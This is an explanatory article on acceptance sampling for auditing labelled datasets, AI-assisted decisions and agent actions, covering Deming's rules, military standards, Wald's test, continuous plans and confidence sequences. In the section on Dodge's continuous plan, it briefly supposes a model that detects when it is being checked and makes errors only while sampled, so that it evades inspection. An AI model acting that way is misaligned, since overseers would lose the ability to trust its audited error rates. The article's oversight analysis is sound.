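An auditor could instead estimate the error rate and compare it with a target. The usual method is to calculate a *confidence interval*, a range that would contain the true rate in a stated proportion of repeated samples. Small samples give wide ranges. Klie and colleagues calculate that for a batch of 1,000 with 5% errors, the margin at 95% confidence is about 4 percentage points either way with a sample of 100, and still about 2.75 points with a sample of 200.

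They compared the two approaches under a strict and a relaxed set of targets.

| | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable rate | 1% | 2% |
| Rejectable rate | 3% | 5% |
| Producer's risk, alpha | 1% | 5% |
| Consumer's risk, beta | 10% | 20% |
| Margin of the confidence interval | ±1 point | ±2 points |

They then simulated 1,000 audits of each of two datasets. CoNLL 2003 contains sentences in which annotators marked names, and 217 of its 3,380 sentences (6.4%) have at least one wrong mark. IMDB contains film reviews labelled positive or negative, and 499 of its 24,799 labels (2.0%) are wrong. The table gives the average number of items a checker would have to inspect. Double sampling takes a second sample only when the first is inconclusive, and sequential sampling checks items one at a time until the result is clear. For both methods, the table shows the versions that stop early.

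| Method | CoNLL, strict | CoNLL, relaxed | IMDB, strict | IMDB, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 585 | 278 | 682 | 305 |
| Double sampling | 361 | 185 | 683 | 348 |
| Sequential sampling | 92 | 98 | 462 | 155 |
| Confidence interval, planned for the acceptable rate | 803 | 288 | 992 | 260 |
| Confidence interval, planned for the rejectable rate | 1,389 | 443 | 1,993 | 501 |

The confidence interval has two rows because the auditor has to guess the error rate before choosing the sample size, a guess that acceptance sampling doesn't require. If the auditor plans for 1% errors and the true rate is 3%, the interval will be wider than intended.

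Under the strict targets, a single sample needs about 30% fewer checks than whichever of the two intervals needs fewer. Under the relaxed targets, it saves almost no checks for CoNLL and needs more for IMDB (305 against 260). The halving of checks that Klie and colleagues report comes from sequential sampling, so an organisation that uses a single sample, the simplest kind of plan, should not expect it.

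This comparison somewhat favors the interval, however. The single samples were sized for a consumer's risk of 5% under the strict targets and 10% under the relaxed ones, half of what the paper lists. At the listed 20%, a single sample for IMDB under the relaxed targets would need only about 225 checks, fewer than the interval needs. The interval also has an easier task in that setting. Its margin of 2 points either way is too wide to separate 2% from 5% reliably, since an estimate of 3.5% would be compatible with both.

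The single plan for a batch of 1,000 under the relaxed targets appears to be misprinted as (425, 8) in one of the paper's figure captions. That plan would fail about half of all batches at the acceptable rate, although the limit is 5%. The plan (245, 8) meets the targets, so the first two digits were probably swapped.

The simulated verdicts matched the formulas' predictions. Almost all the CoNLL audits ended in rejection under both sets of targets, since the dataset's 6.4% error rate is above either rejectable rate. Most IMDB audits ended in acceptance under the relaxed targets. Under the strict ones the results were mixed, because IMDB's 2.0% error rate lies midway between the acceptable 1% and the rejectable 3%, and two honest auditors could easily have reached opposite verdicts on the same dataset. The simulations confirm the arithmetic, but this was to be expected, because the program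 drew its samples at random and had a record of which items were wrong. They did not test whether checkers would find those errors, or at what cost.

### China's rule for training data

At least one government has written a rule of this form for AI training data. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the cybersecurity committee of China's national standards body, requires providers to draw at least 4,000 items at random from their training data and have people check them. At least 96% must be free of 31 listed risks, including copyright infringement and incitement to subvert the state. Its successor, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps both numbers but applies them separately to text, images, audio and video,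 and places them in an appendix of reference methods.

With the minimum sample, the rule is the plan (4000, 160). Training datasets are so large that the binomial formula applies.

| True share of failing items | Chance that the dataset passes |
|---|---|
| 3% | over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 96% |
| 4% | 52% |
| 4.5% | 7% |
| 5% | 0.2% |

This curve is much steeper than the one for (132, 3). A dataset at 3.5% nearly always passes, and one at 4.5% nearly always fails. The sample is large enough for a dataset of any size, so even a provider with a billion documents gains little by checking more than 4,000.

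The limit is weak because a dataset of ten million items with 3% failing will almost certainly pass, even though it contains 300,000 items that the authorities consider unsafe. Passing also doesn't show that at least 96% of the whole dataset is acceptable, because a dataset with exactly 4% failing passes about half the time. To reduce that chance to 5% or less, the acceptance number would have to be 139 instead of 160.

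Both documents also require an automated check, by keywords or classification models, of at least 10% of the data, with a pass rate of 98%. Here too the sample is a fixed percentage, so ten million items require at least a million checks, far more than is statistically necessary. The excess does little harm because software does the checking, but checking more items doesn't help find risks that the software can't recognise.

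The rules for labels are looser. For ordinary annotation, the 2025 standard requires providers to have people sample every batch and to redo the batch if they find inaccurate content. Read literally, this sets an acceptance number of zero but no sample size. If 1% of labels are wrong, a provider who checks 10 labels per batch will pass 90% of batches, while one who checks 100 will pass only 37%. The more careful provider therefore has to redo far more work of the same quality. For annotation meant to make a model safer, the standard requires a reviewer to approve every item instead of a sample.

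The rule for choosing data sources also gives no sample size. Providers may not collect from a source if a random check finds that more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". If the check sampled 20 items and allowed one failure, a source with 10% of such content would still pass 39% of the time.

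## Rejected lots and the question whether sampling pays

A limit on errors has no effect until somebody decides what to do with the lots that exceed it. Brown and Rutemiller's *A Cost Analysis of Sampling Inspection Under Military Standard 105D* lists the usual choices in manufacturing: the buyer returns the lot, pays less for it, checks every item in it, or scraps it. A buyer of labels has all these choices. For decisions about people, the realistic choices are to check the rest of the lot, return it to the worker, or suspend the process that produced it.

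### What a rejection costs

Checking the rejected lots can cost more than all the sampling. In Brown and Rutemiller's example, a factory submits lots of 500 with 5% defects, the inspector uses the plan (20, 2), and each check costs $2. Only 7.5% of the lots fail, but inspection costs 22.4 cents per item made. The samples account for 8 cents of that, and checking the rest of the failed lots accounts for the other 14.4 cents, almost two-thirds of the total.

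A rejected lot also creates unscheduled work. Reviewing the sample of 132 from the week's 5,000 decisions takes just over two hours at one minute each, and a rejection adds another 81 hours. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming saw this unscheduled work as a drawback of every plan in which a sample determines how much more to inspect. Deming (1989), in *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, adds that a production manager who is short of parts may take them whether or not they have been inspected.

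Returning a lot helps only if the worker can do better the second time. *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (Deming, 1975) describes a trucking company that sent its drivers a letter after every mistake. In one year 150 drivers made 617 mistakes, about four each. If all the drivers had been equally prone to mistakes, it is very unlikely that any of them would have made 12 or more. Seven did, but they had also driven unusually high mileages. Deming thought the letters to the other drivers did harm, because they blamed people for faults that only management could fix. A model that gets its lot back with the same prompt will probably make the same kinds of errors again, so someone has to change the prompt or the guidelines, or give the work to another worker.

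Under military standard 105D, an inspector must also stop sampling if a producer's record is bad enough to keep ten consecutive lots under the standard's stricter limits. Sampling can resume once the producer improves, and Brown and Rutemiller assume that inspectors check every item until then. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be to pause it or require human approval of each action.

### The average error rate after inspection

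Suppose the checker corrects every error in the samples and in the rejected lots, and never makes a mistake. The only errors left are then in the uninspected part of the accepted lots. Their average share of all the work is the *average outgoing quality*, or AOQ, which despite its name is an error rate:

AOQ = P(pass) × p × (N − n) / N

A lot passes with probability P(pass) and then still contains N − n uninspected items, of which a share p is wrong on average. Dividing the number of errors by N gives the error rate. The formula gives the following results for the (132, 3) plan and lots of 5,000 decisions.

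| Error rate before inspection | Chance that the lot passes | Average error rate after inspection | Average number of checks per lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.48% | 154 |
| 1% | 95.6% | 0.93% | 347 |
| 2% | 72.8% | 1.42% | 1,456 |
| 3% | 43.8% | 1.28% | 2,866 |
| 5% | 9.9% | 0.48% | 4,517 |

The error rate after inspection is highest, at about 1.4%, when the rate before inspection is about 2.2%. It is lower for better work because there are fewer errors to begin with, and lower for worse work because the checker re-checks most lots. Someone who gets 5% of decisions wrong therefore has the same error rate after inspection as someone who gets 0.5% wrong, but only because the checker does nearly 30 times as much checking.

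The 1.4% is an average over many lots. When 2.2% of decisions are wrong, a third of the lots leave inspection with no errors and the other two-thirds still have an error rate of about 2.1%. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, explains that Dodge and Romig designed their limit on the average error rate for use when a factory mixes its lots in a common storeroom. Labels combined in one training set fit that description. The average is less meaningful for benefit claims, because a claimant whose case was in an accepted lot gains nothing from the corrections in a rejected one.

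The formula also applies only to work that can still be changed. An organisation can hold back labels until the audit is over, or hold back decisions as drafts, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals did. But most of an agent's actions, such as sending an email, take effect at once and can't be undone. If an auditor samples last week's unflagged stream and rejects it, the harm has already happened, and re-checking all 995,000 actions would take about 16,600 hours. The outgoing error rate then equals the incoming one, and the audit can only change what happens to the next lot. Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, calls this kind of study *analytic*, because it aims to improve the process that will produce future work. An *enumerative* study counts something in an existing collection, such as the errors in a lot awaiting release.

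### Mood's theorem

In 1943 the statistician Alexander Mood proved a result that undermines the use of samples to decide which lots to re-check. Suppose a process gets each item wrong with the same probability p, independently of every other item. If a checker inspects 132 randomly chosen items from a lot of 5,000, the expected number of errors among the other 4,868 is 4,868 × p, whether the sample contains no errors or ten.

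This is surprising because lots with more errors tend to produce samples with more errors. An error in the sample suggests that the lot's total is higher, but for any given total, it also leaves one fewer error in the rest of the lot. In lots from a perfectly steady process, these two effects cancel exactly.

The algebra is short. Write q for 1 − p. The probability of finding r errors in the sample with s more in the rest is the probability that the lot has r + s errors, multiplied by the hypergeometric probability that r of them fall in the sample:

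C(N, r + s) × p^(r + s) × q^(N − r − s) × C(r + s, r) × C(N − r − s, n − r) / C(N, n)

Writing out the factorials and cancelling turns this into

[C(n, r) × p^r × q^(n − r)] × [C(N − n, s) × p^s × q^(N − n − s)]

The first bracket is the probability of r errors in the sample, and the second is the probability of s errors in the rest of the lot. The two counts are independent because their joint probability is the product of these separate probabilities.

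Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory ... A Response*, uses a version of this derivation to show that a sample carries some information about its lot, because it is part of the lot, and to correct two writers who had concluded that it carries none. Finding r errors changes the expected total from Np to (N − n)p + r. But this reduces the variance of the estimate only by the fraction n/N, which is 2.6% for a sample of 132 from 5,000. Once the checker has corrected the errors in the sample, that gain disappears, because all the remaining errors are among the uninspected items. Barnett was defending sampling theory, but agrees with Mood that for a steady process it makes no sense to use the sample to decide whether to inspect the rest.

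In the steady process from *Statistical Quality Control*, an inspector who sampled 5 items from each lot of 50 rejected 18.5% of the lots. Re-checking the rejected lots would lower the average error rate from 4% to 2.9%, but it would take about 13 checks per lot, or 27% of all items. Checking any 27% of the items would also have removed 27% of the errors.

The same is true of the 5,000 decisions. At a steady error rate of 3%, the checker inspects 57% of all decisions on average under the (132, 3) plan, and this removes 57% of the errors. The plan concentrates the checks on some lots, but if the process is steady, those lots are no worse than the others.

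### Deming's all-or-none rule

If every check has the same probability p of finding an error, either all checks are worth their cost or none are. Let k1 be the cost of checking one item and k2 the extra cost of an error that escapes. A check costs k1 and saves k2 with probability p, so it pays when p is greater than k1/k2. Deming turned this into a rule to inspect everything if p is above k1/k2 and nothing if it is below.

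Suppose it costs $2 to check a decision and $400 to deal with a wrong one that has gone out. The break-even error rate is 2/400, or 0.5%. The table shows the expected cost of checks and escaped errors per lot of 5,000 decisions.

| True error rate | Check nothing | Use (132, 3) and re-check rejected lots | Check everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $4,000 | $4,200 | $10,000 |
| 0.5% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
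| 1% | $20,000 | $19,300 | $10,000 |
| 2% | $40,000 | $31,300 | $10,000 |
| 5% | $100,000 | $18,700 | $10,000 |

The sampling plan is never the cheapest choice for any n and c, except at the break-even rate, where it ties. This also holds if the checker makes mistakes, provided the mistakes are independent of each other. However, a checker who catches only half the errors doubles the break-even rate.

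The plan is also poorly matched to the costs in the table. The (132, 3) plan nearly always accepts lots with 1% errors, although at these prices such lots are worth checking in full. Its chance of passing a lot falls to 50% at an error rate of about 2.8%. Hald describes a system of plans that sets this 50% point at the break-even rate, and by that standard (132, 3) suits an organisation whose escaped errors cost about $72 each. Auditors usually choose a plan from two error rates and two customary risks, which Hald considers a last resort because the risks should depend on the costs and the lot size.

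Deming's examples show that getting this wrong can be an expensive mistake for firms. A television manufacturer tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Replacing a faulty circuit later cost $30, so the break-even rate was 1%, but only about 1.5 in 10,000 were faulty. The tests wasted 29.6 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 circuits, almost a tenth of the cost of making the set.

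In an example from the Irving Trust Company, a New York bank, the rule led to the opposite conclusion. Reviewing a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500, so the break-even error rate was 1 in 2,000. The clerks made at least one error per 1,000 transactions, so the rule required checking every transaction.

### When error rates vary or are unknown

The proof and the rule both depend on a steady process. Suppose instead that nine lots in ten have 0.2% errors and the tenth has 5%, and that nobody knows beforehand which lots are bad. At the same prices, checking nothing costs an average of $13,600 per lot and checking everything costs $10,000. The (132, 3) plan costs about $5,600, because it nearly always passes the good lots and rejects 90% of the bad ones. An auditor who knew which lots were bad could lower the average only slightly further, to $4,600.

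Deming accepted sampling under such conditions. For a process in what Deming called a state of chaos, the book recommends rules that Joyce Orsini worked out in a 1982 dissertation:

- If an escaped error costs at least 1,000 times as much as a check, inspect everything.
- If it costs less than 10 times as much, inspect nothing.
- Between those limits, inspect 200 items, accept the lot if there are no errors, and inspect the rest if there are any.

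An error that costs $400 is 200 times as expensive as a $2 check, so the plan would be (200, 0). With the mixture of good and bad lots just described, this plan costs about $6,500 per lot, somewhat more than (132, 3), but it is much safer if the auditor has misjudged the mixture. If the error rate is a steady 1%, for instance, (200, 0) costs $11,300 per lot and (132, 3) costs $19,300, because (200, 0) sends most lots to a full check.

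Hald treats sampling as a kind of insurance. In the model behind one of Dodge and Romig's systems, the process is normally steady and good. If it always stayed that way, the producer should accept every lot without inspection. The producer samples because the process will sooner or later go wrong. For an organisation that normally makes errors in 0.2% of its decisions, the (132, 3) plan adds about $160 to the cost of a normal lot and saves about $81,000 on a lot with 5% errors. The plan therefore costs less than no inspection if more than about one lot in 500 is that bad. In Hald's experience, the normal error rate usually varies from lot to lot as well, so sampling has more to detect.

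Deming's rule assumes that *control charts*, which plot a process's results over time against limits for normal variation, keep bad batches from ever reaching the inspector. In the manufacturing cases Papadakis analysed, following the rule saved money, but several processes never became good enough to stop full inspection, even over a long period.

In *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, a thesis about a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, Puntel (1995) objects that a firm has to inspect many items before it knows the error rate well enough to decide whether to inspect, and has to do so again from time to time because the rate may change. Puntel also argues that Mood's theorem would discredit control charts, which rely on samples too. This argument is only partly right. While the rate stays constant, a chart gives no information about the uninspected items either,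 but its purpose is to show when the rate has changed.

Costs are at least as hard to estimate. Puntel warns that one analyst can reach completely different answers by counting slightly different expenses, and that analysts tempted to overstate the cost of an escaped error will end up inspecting everything. Few organisations could estimate the cost of a missed harmful action to within a factor of ten, and an error that large can reverse the decision. The invented organisation's monitor, for example, missed 500 harmful actions among 995,000, a rate of 0.05%. Suppose people could check each of those 995,000 actions before it took effect, for $2. If the average miss costs $1,000, the break-even rate is 0.2% and the rule is to check nothing. At $10,000, the break-even rate is 0.02% and the rule is to check everything, for about $2 million a week.

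The all-or-none result also assumes that the costs of separate errors simply add up. Ten wrong refusals in one week may cost far more than ten times the cost of one if a newspaper notices the pattern. An organisation with three checkers also can't inspect everything, even when full inspection is the best choice under the rule.

### Which case a fixed model version resembles

A model with a fixed version and prompt, working through a steady supply of similar cases, is closer to Mood's process than most human workers are, because it doesn't tire or learn from one week to the next. People's error rates drift for many reasons. Deming stressed that even a manufacturing process isn't naturally steady, and becomes so only through a long effort to remove the special causes of excessive variation one by one.

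For such a model, whether a weekly lot passes or fails is mostly chance. If its error rate stays at 2%, it will fail the (132, 3) plan in 27% of weeks, and the uninspected decisions in those weeks will be no worse than in the others. The organisation would do better to pool the samples and make one decision about the version. Ten weeks of samples contain 1,320 decisions. If 26 of them are wrong, the error rate is probably between 1.3% and 2.9%, far above the break-even rate of 0.5%, and the organisation should check every decision or replace the model. If only three are wrong, the range is about 0.05% to 0.7%, which includes the break-even rate, so even ten weeks of samples are not enough to show whether checking every decision is worthwhile.

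Mood's theorem treats p as known, but nobody knows p on the first day of a new version. If the version's error rate might be either 0.2% or 5%, the first sample of 132 will usually show which, and so provide a lot of information about the uninspected decisions. The same applies whenever the supplier updates the model without notice or someone edits the prompt. It also applies when a different kind of case starts to arrive, because even an unchanged version's error rate can vary with the mix of cases.

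For this reason, some inspection continues even under the rule "inspect nothing". Deming advised firms always to have information and to examine at least some incoming lots. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) likewise advises readers who apply the rule to keep inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is steady. Barnett points out that samples from a steady process's lots are statistically the same as samples taken directly from the process, so an auditor can plot them on a control chart.

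The chart needs a different limit from the acceptance number. For a model with a steady 2% error rate, samples of 132 contain 2.6 errors on average, and the customary limit of three standard deviations above the average is about 7.5. A weekly sample with five errors fails the (132, 3) plan, but it takes eight to give good reason to think that the model has changed. The higher limit makes false alarms rare but delays the detection of real changes. If the error rate jumped to 5%, only about a third of the weekly samples would contain eight or more errors, so the auditor would need about three weeks on average to notice.

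## Sampling in stages and adjusting the audit rate over time

Under a plan such as (132, 3), the auditor sets the sample size before seeing any results. This often wastes effort. If the first 40 labels include four errors, the lot fails regardless of what the other 92 checks find. If a contractor has passed twenty lots in a row, the auditor might reasonably check fewer labels in the twenty-first.

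### Taking a second sample only when the first is unclear

For lots of 1,000, *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a *double sampling* plan that can replace (134, 3). The checker inspects 88 labels. The lot passes with at most one error and fails with four or more. If there are two or three, the checker inspects another 88, and the lot passes if the two samples together contain no more than four errors. Lots with 1% errors pass 98% of the time and lots with 5% errors pass 8% of the time, almost the same as under (134, 3).

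At a 1% error rate, the first sample settles 79% of lots, and the average number of checks falls from 134 to 106. At 3%, about half the lots need the second sample, and the average is 131. A lot that needs both samples takes 176 checks, so the organisation needs more checking capacity than under the single plan. A second sample can also delay the lot by a week if an expert panel meets weekly to judge disputed labels.

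The international standard for two-stage audits is ISO 28596:2022, which covers accounting records and internal controls as well as goods. The first sample passes only if it contains no errors. Its size depends on the error rate the auditor will tolerate, the confidence level, and how much the auditor trusts the process, based mainly on past results. For a tolerance of 1% at the lowest confidence level, the standard sets the first sample at 181 items with low trust, 148 with medium trust and 120 with high trust.

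One of the standard's examples is close to an audit of human oversight. A retailer's staff sign delivery notes to confirm that they have inspected incoming goods. An auditor who has high trust in the retailer and would tolerate 5% unsigned notes examines 32. All are signed, so the auditor treats the control as effective. But if 5% of the notes were unsigned, a sample of 32 would still include no unsigned notes 19% of the time. A signature also doesn't prove that anyone looked at the goods, just as a reviewer can approve AI advice without reading it.

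A lot at the tolerated fault rate can still have a good chance of passing under this standard, so the tolerance is not a rejectable rate. In another example, a buyer who tolerates 3% faulty screws inspects 63, accepts the lot if none are faulty, and rejects it if five or more are. If one to four are faulty, the buyer inspects 228 more and accepts the lot if the total is eight or fewer. Under this plan, a lot with exactly 3% faulty screws passes about 52% of the time, and a lot with 5% passes 7% of the time.

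### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald went further with a test, published in 1945, that reconsiders the decision after every item. It compares how well the acceptable and rejectable error rates explain the results so far. Accendo Reliability sets up the test with the values used throughout this example, an acceptable rate of 1% and a rejectable rate of 5%, with alpha at 5% and beta at 10%.

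The checker keeps a running ratio, which starts at 1 and measures how much better a 5% error rate fits the results than a 1% rate. An error is five times as likely at 5% as at 1%, so each error multiplies the ratio by 5. A correct item is slightly less likely at 5%, so each one multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The lot fails when the ratio reaches (1 − beta)/alpha, which is 18. It passes when the ratio falls to beta/(1 − alpha), which is about 0.105.

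After 55 correct items in a row, the ratio is 0.103 and the lot passes. If the first nine items include two errors, the ratio is 25 × 0.96⁷, or nearly 19, and the lot fails. The checker can use a short table instead of calculating the ratio during the audit.

| Errors found so far | Reject if they all fall within the first | Otherwise accept after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 55 items |
| 1 | – | 95 items |
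| 2 | 9 items | 135 items |
| 3 | 49 items | 175 items |
| 4 | 90 items | 215 items |

Each error postpones acceptance by 40 items. For large lots, the average number of checks compares with the other plans as follows.

| True error rate | Single plan (132, 3) | Double plan (88, then 88) | Wald's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 132 | 89 | 60 |
| 1% | 132 | 106 | 85 |
| 2.5% | 132 | 129 | 118 |
| 5% | 132 | 114 | 71 |

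Wald's test saves the most checks when the lot is clearly good or clearly bad. It needs more checks when the error rate lies between the two targets, because the results don't fit one target much better than the other. At an error rate of 2.5%, about a third of lots are still undecided after 132 checks, and 7% after 255. In simulations by Klie and colleagues, sequential sampling also saved the most checks on the dataset whose error rate was above both targets.

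In principle, the test could go on forever. *Statistical Quality Control* says that inspectors usually stop it after a reasonable number of items. Before starting, the auditor should choose that number and the verdict that will apply if the test is still undecided when it reaches that number.

The order of the checks matters more here than in a single plan. If the checker works through a contractor's labels in the order they arrived, 55 correct ones may show only that the contractor was careful at the start, so the auditor has to shuffle the lot first. The test also requires each verdict before the next check begins, so it suits one checker better than ten working in parallel.

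### Using the record to decide how much to check

Double and sequential plans treat each lot as if it were the first. The switching rules in military standard 105D take account of earlier lots too. Brown and Rutemiller, in *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics of the MIL-STD-105D Sampling*, set them out:

- Inspection starts at the *normal* level. If two of any five consecutive lots fail, the inspector switches to *tightened* inspection, usually with the same sample size and a lower acceptance number.
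- Five accepted lots in a row restore normal inspection.
- After ten accepted lots with few defects in total, the inspector may switch to *reduced* inspection, with a much smaller sample, provided that production is steady.

Reduced inspection has two limits. One decides whether the lot passes, and a lower one decides whether the next lot returns to normal inspection. For a contractor's labels, the three levels might look like this:

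| Level | Rule | Chance that a lot with 1% errors passes | Chance that a lot with 5% errors passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 132 checks, at most 3 errors | 96% | 10% |
| Tightened | 132 checks, at most 2 errors | 85% | 4% |
| Reduced | 50 checks, at most 3 errors; return to normal after 2 or more | over 99% | 76% |

If a contractor's work deteriorates during reduced inspection, the auditor will therefore probably accept the first bad lot, but there is a 72% chance that the sample will contain enough errors to restore normal inspection for the next one. Reduced inspection is reasonable only if the past record is a good guide to the next lot. When there is a new model version or a new team at the contractor, the auditor should return to normal inspection without waiting for errors, because the past record is then a poor guide. A worker who knows that inspection is lighter may also take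 advantage of it.

Critics of the standard, especially Japanese manufacturers, objected that its rules treat decent producers too harshly. In one plan Brown and Rutemiller analysed, the acceptable defect rate is 0.4%, yet a producer who always delivers exactly that rate has only 86% of lots accepted in the long run. A producer at 0.8% has 43% accepted. Brown and Rutemiller's own simpler rules, which drop the limits on total defects, raise acceptance at 0.4% only to 87%.

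*Skip-lot sampling* saves more work by leaving some lots unchecked. SQC Online's *Switching Between Screening and Sampling According to CSP-1* describes a plan in which the inspector checks every lot until a set number in a row have passed, then checks only a fraction of them, and returns to checking every lot after a failure. If the auditor checks a random one in four weekly lots using the (132, 3) plan and the contractor's error rate jumps to 5%, a lot fails after 4.4 weeks on average, compared with 1.1 weeks if the auditor checks every lot. Skipping lots is hard to justify when errors need to be caught within a month.

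### Dodge's plan for a stream without lots

Some work doesn't form natural lots because decisions go out one by one through the day, and any lot would be an arbitrary period of time. Dodge published a plan for such streams in 1943, with conveyor belts in mind. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), from Bell Laboratories, describes the rule. The inspector checks every item until i in a row are free of defects, then checks only a fraction f of the items that follow, and goes back to checking every item as soon as a defect is found.

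An auditor can adjust how many items in a row must pass by changing the sampling fraction f, since a shorter run requires a larger f. In an example from a later military standard, reproduced by EMilSpec, a producer who doesn't want to clear 116 items in a row may choose 50 by agreeing to a larger f.

Suppose the invented organisation applies the plan to its 5,000 weekly decisions, 1,000 each working day, with i at 100 and f at 10%. It holds each decision until the checker inspects it or lets it through, and it corrects every error found. When 0.5% of decisions are wrong, the checker spends roughly two and a half hours a day inspecting about 155 decisions, and 0.42% of decisions go out wrong.

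On Wednesday morning the vendor updates the model that recommends decisions. Staff accept many of its new mistakes, and the error rate jumps to 5%. If the checker is sampling at the time, they find the first error after 200 decisions on average, before lunch. By then about nine wrong decisions have gone out.

The checker now inspects every decision. At a 5% error rate, it needs about 3,400 decisions to get a run of 100 correct ones, so full checking will almost certainly last until somebody fixes the problem. If the organisation restores the old model on Thursday, the checker will need about 130 more decisions to complete a clean run and return to sampling.

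With weekly lots and the (132, 3) plan, the auditor would have drawn the sample after Friday's work. If the decisions had taken effect immediately, about 150 wrong ones would have gone out by then. The continuous plan reacts much faster, but it requires people on standby. Full checking begins without notice and takes nearly 17 hours a day at one minute per decision, more than six times the usual load. An organisation that can't find two more checkers by Wednesday lunchtime has to stop issuing decisions or abandon the plan.

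The plan also limits the average error rate after inspection. With these settings and a steady process, that rate is at most about 1.1%, which occurs when 2% of decisions are wrong. *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (Lieberman, 1953) proved that a limit exists even without a steady process, but the limit is different and, with these settings, much higher. The worst case is a process that makes no errors during full checks and only errors during sampling. Each cycle then consists of 100 correct decisions and, on average, ten wrong ones, nine of which go unchecked, so the error rate after inspection is 8.2%. This pattern would not occur by accident, but a model that could detect when it was being checked might come closer to it.

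*Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production* (Girshick, 1948) describes a plan that the US Census Bureau used to check clerks' coding and punch-card work. The plan does not require a steady process. The inspector divides the stream of work into segments of k items, checks one random item in each, and stops at the m-th error. If that took at least N segments, the inspector starts a new count. If it took n segments, where n is less than N, the inspector checks every item in the next N − n segments before starting a new count.

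The inspector sees one item in k, so each error found suggests that another k − 1 escaped. About (k − 1) × m errors therefore escape in every stretch of at least N segments, and the long-run average error rate after inspection can't exceed (k − 1)/k × m/N, whatever the process does. With k = 10, m = 3 and N = 250, the limit is 1.08%, almost the same as for Dodge's plan with a steady process.

However, this plan reacts slowly after a good period. At a 0.5% error rate, the third error takes 600 segments on average to appear, so by Wednesday morning the current count will more often than not have passed 250 segments. The first errors after the update then complete that count without triggering a full check. The inspector has to find three more errors, which takes another 600 decisions. Girshick warned that under another plan of the same family, a long good record could let through a great deal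 of bad work in this way, and that outgoing quality could be very uneven even while its average stayed within the limit. One suggested remedy was to use two sampling rates and switch to the stricter one after any full check.

### Why repeated looks spoil an ordinary interval

All these plans let the auditor stop early because somebody worked out the stopping rules and their risks in advance. Many audits have no such rules. Instead, a manager watches an error rate and its 95% confidence interval on a dashboard and ends the audit when the answer looks clear.

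The 95% confidence level holds if the auditor calculates the interval once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. Each further look is another chance for the interval to miss the true rate. Successive looks share most of their data, so their misses overlap, but at least one interval still misses in about 14% of audits with five evenly spaced looks and about 19% with ten. A manager who stops at the first interval that excludes the promised error rate will accuse too many honest contractors of breaking their promise. If the auditor never stops looking, a false accusation is eventually certain, as *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* points out for the equivalent statistical test.

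A *confidence sequence* fixes this. It is a series of intervals, one after each check, calculated so that there is at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The auditor can then look at the results after every item and stop at any time, for any reason.

The construction is easiest to understand as gambling, and Wald's ratio is an example. If 1% of items are wrong, each audited item has a 1% chance of multiplying the ratio by 5 and a 99% chance of multiplying it by 0.95/0.99. The average multiplier is 0.05 + 0.95 = 1, so the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Ville's inequality states that a gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, however long the game lasts.

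To build a confidence sequence, the auditor's software plays a separate game against every possible error rate. The game against the true rate is fair, so its gambler will probably never reach $20. The games against other rates favour the gambler if the bets are sensible. The software rules out each rate whose gambler reaches $20, and the remaining rates form the interval. An auditor with limits of 1% and 5% could accept the lot once the whole interval is below 5%, or reject it once the whole interval is above 1%, whichever happens first.

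### From financial audits to wildlife labels

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies this construction to company accounts. Election officials already used risk-limiting audits to test announced results. In the financial version, the auditor estimates the fraction of the total money that is misstated and keeps sampling until the interval is narrow enough. The method is more likely to draw large transactions, and it corrects for the unequal chances.

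It can also use an AI system's guesses about which transactions are misstated. Good guesses reduce the number of checks the auditor needs. The method stops relying on guesses that prove useless, and the interval stays valid in either case. This suits oversight work, where a model's guesses about labels are easy to get but of unknown accuracy. The paper's evidence comes from simulations, though, and a later comparison on real labels was less favorable.

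Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*. Their method, ATLAS, audits category labels in an existing dataset. They tested it on 33,403 camera-trap records of wildlife in Kenya, each with a submitted label and an expert's correction. A biodiversity credit programme pays landowners based on such records.

ATLAS first divides the records into groups, for example by submitted label. Then it repeats these steps:

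1. Predict from the checks so far how often labels in each group are wrong, and how.
2. Choose a group at random, favouring large groups and those where the corrections are hardest to predict. A fixed share of the choices ignores the predictions, so that every group stays in play.
3. Have an expert check one random record from that group.
4. Adjust the estimate, correcting for the unequal chances, and update the confidence sequence.

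The audit ends when the interval is narrow enough. Bad predictions make it longer but don't invalidate it.

Across 100 simulated audits, ATLAS needed a median of 603 checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence. An earlier confidence sequence from 2020 needed 4,021, and the better of two versions of the financial method needed 2,016. Most of the improvement over the 2020 method came from the calculation rather than the choice of records to check, since ATLAS needed only 814 checks when records were drawn uniformly at random.

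Clever selection helps little when the groups are alike. On a corrected version of ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, it reduced the median number of checks only from 1,539 to 1,394. Being able to look at the results at any time requires more checks. On the same dataset, an ordinary interval with a sample size fixed in advance would have needed 748, although that figure relies on an approximation and on knowing the true variance.

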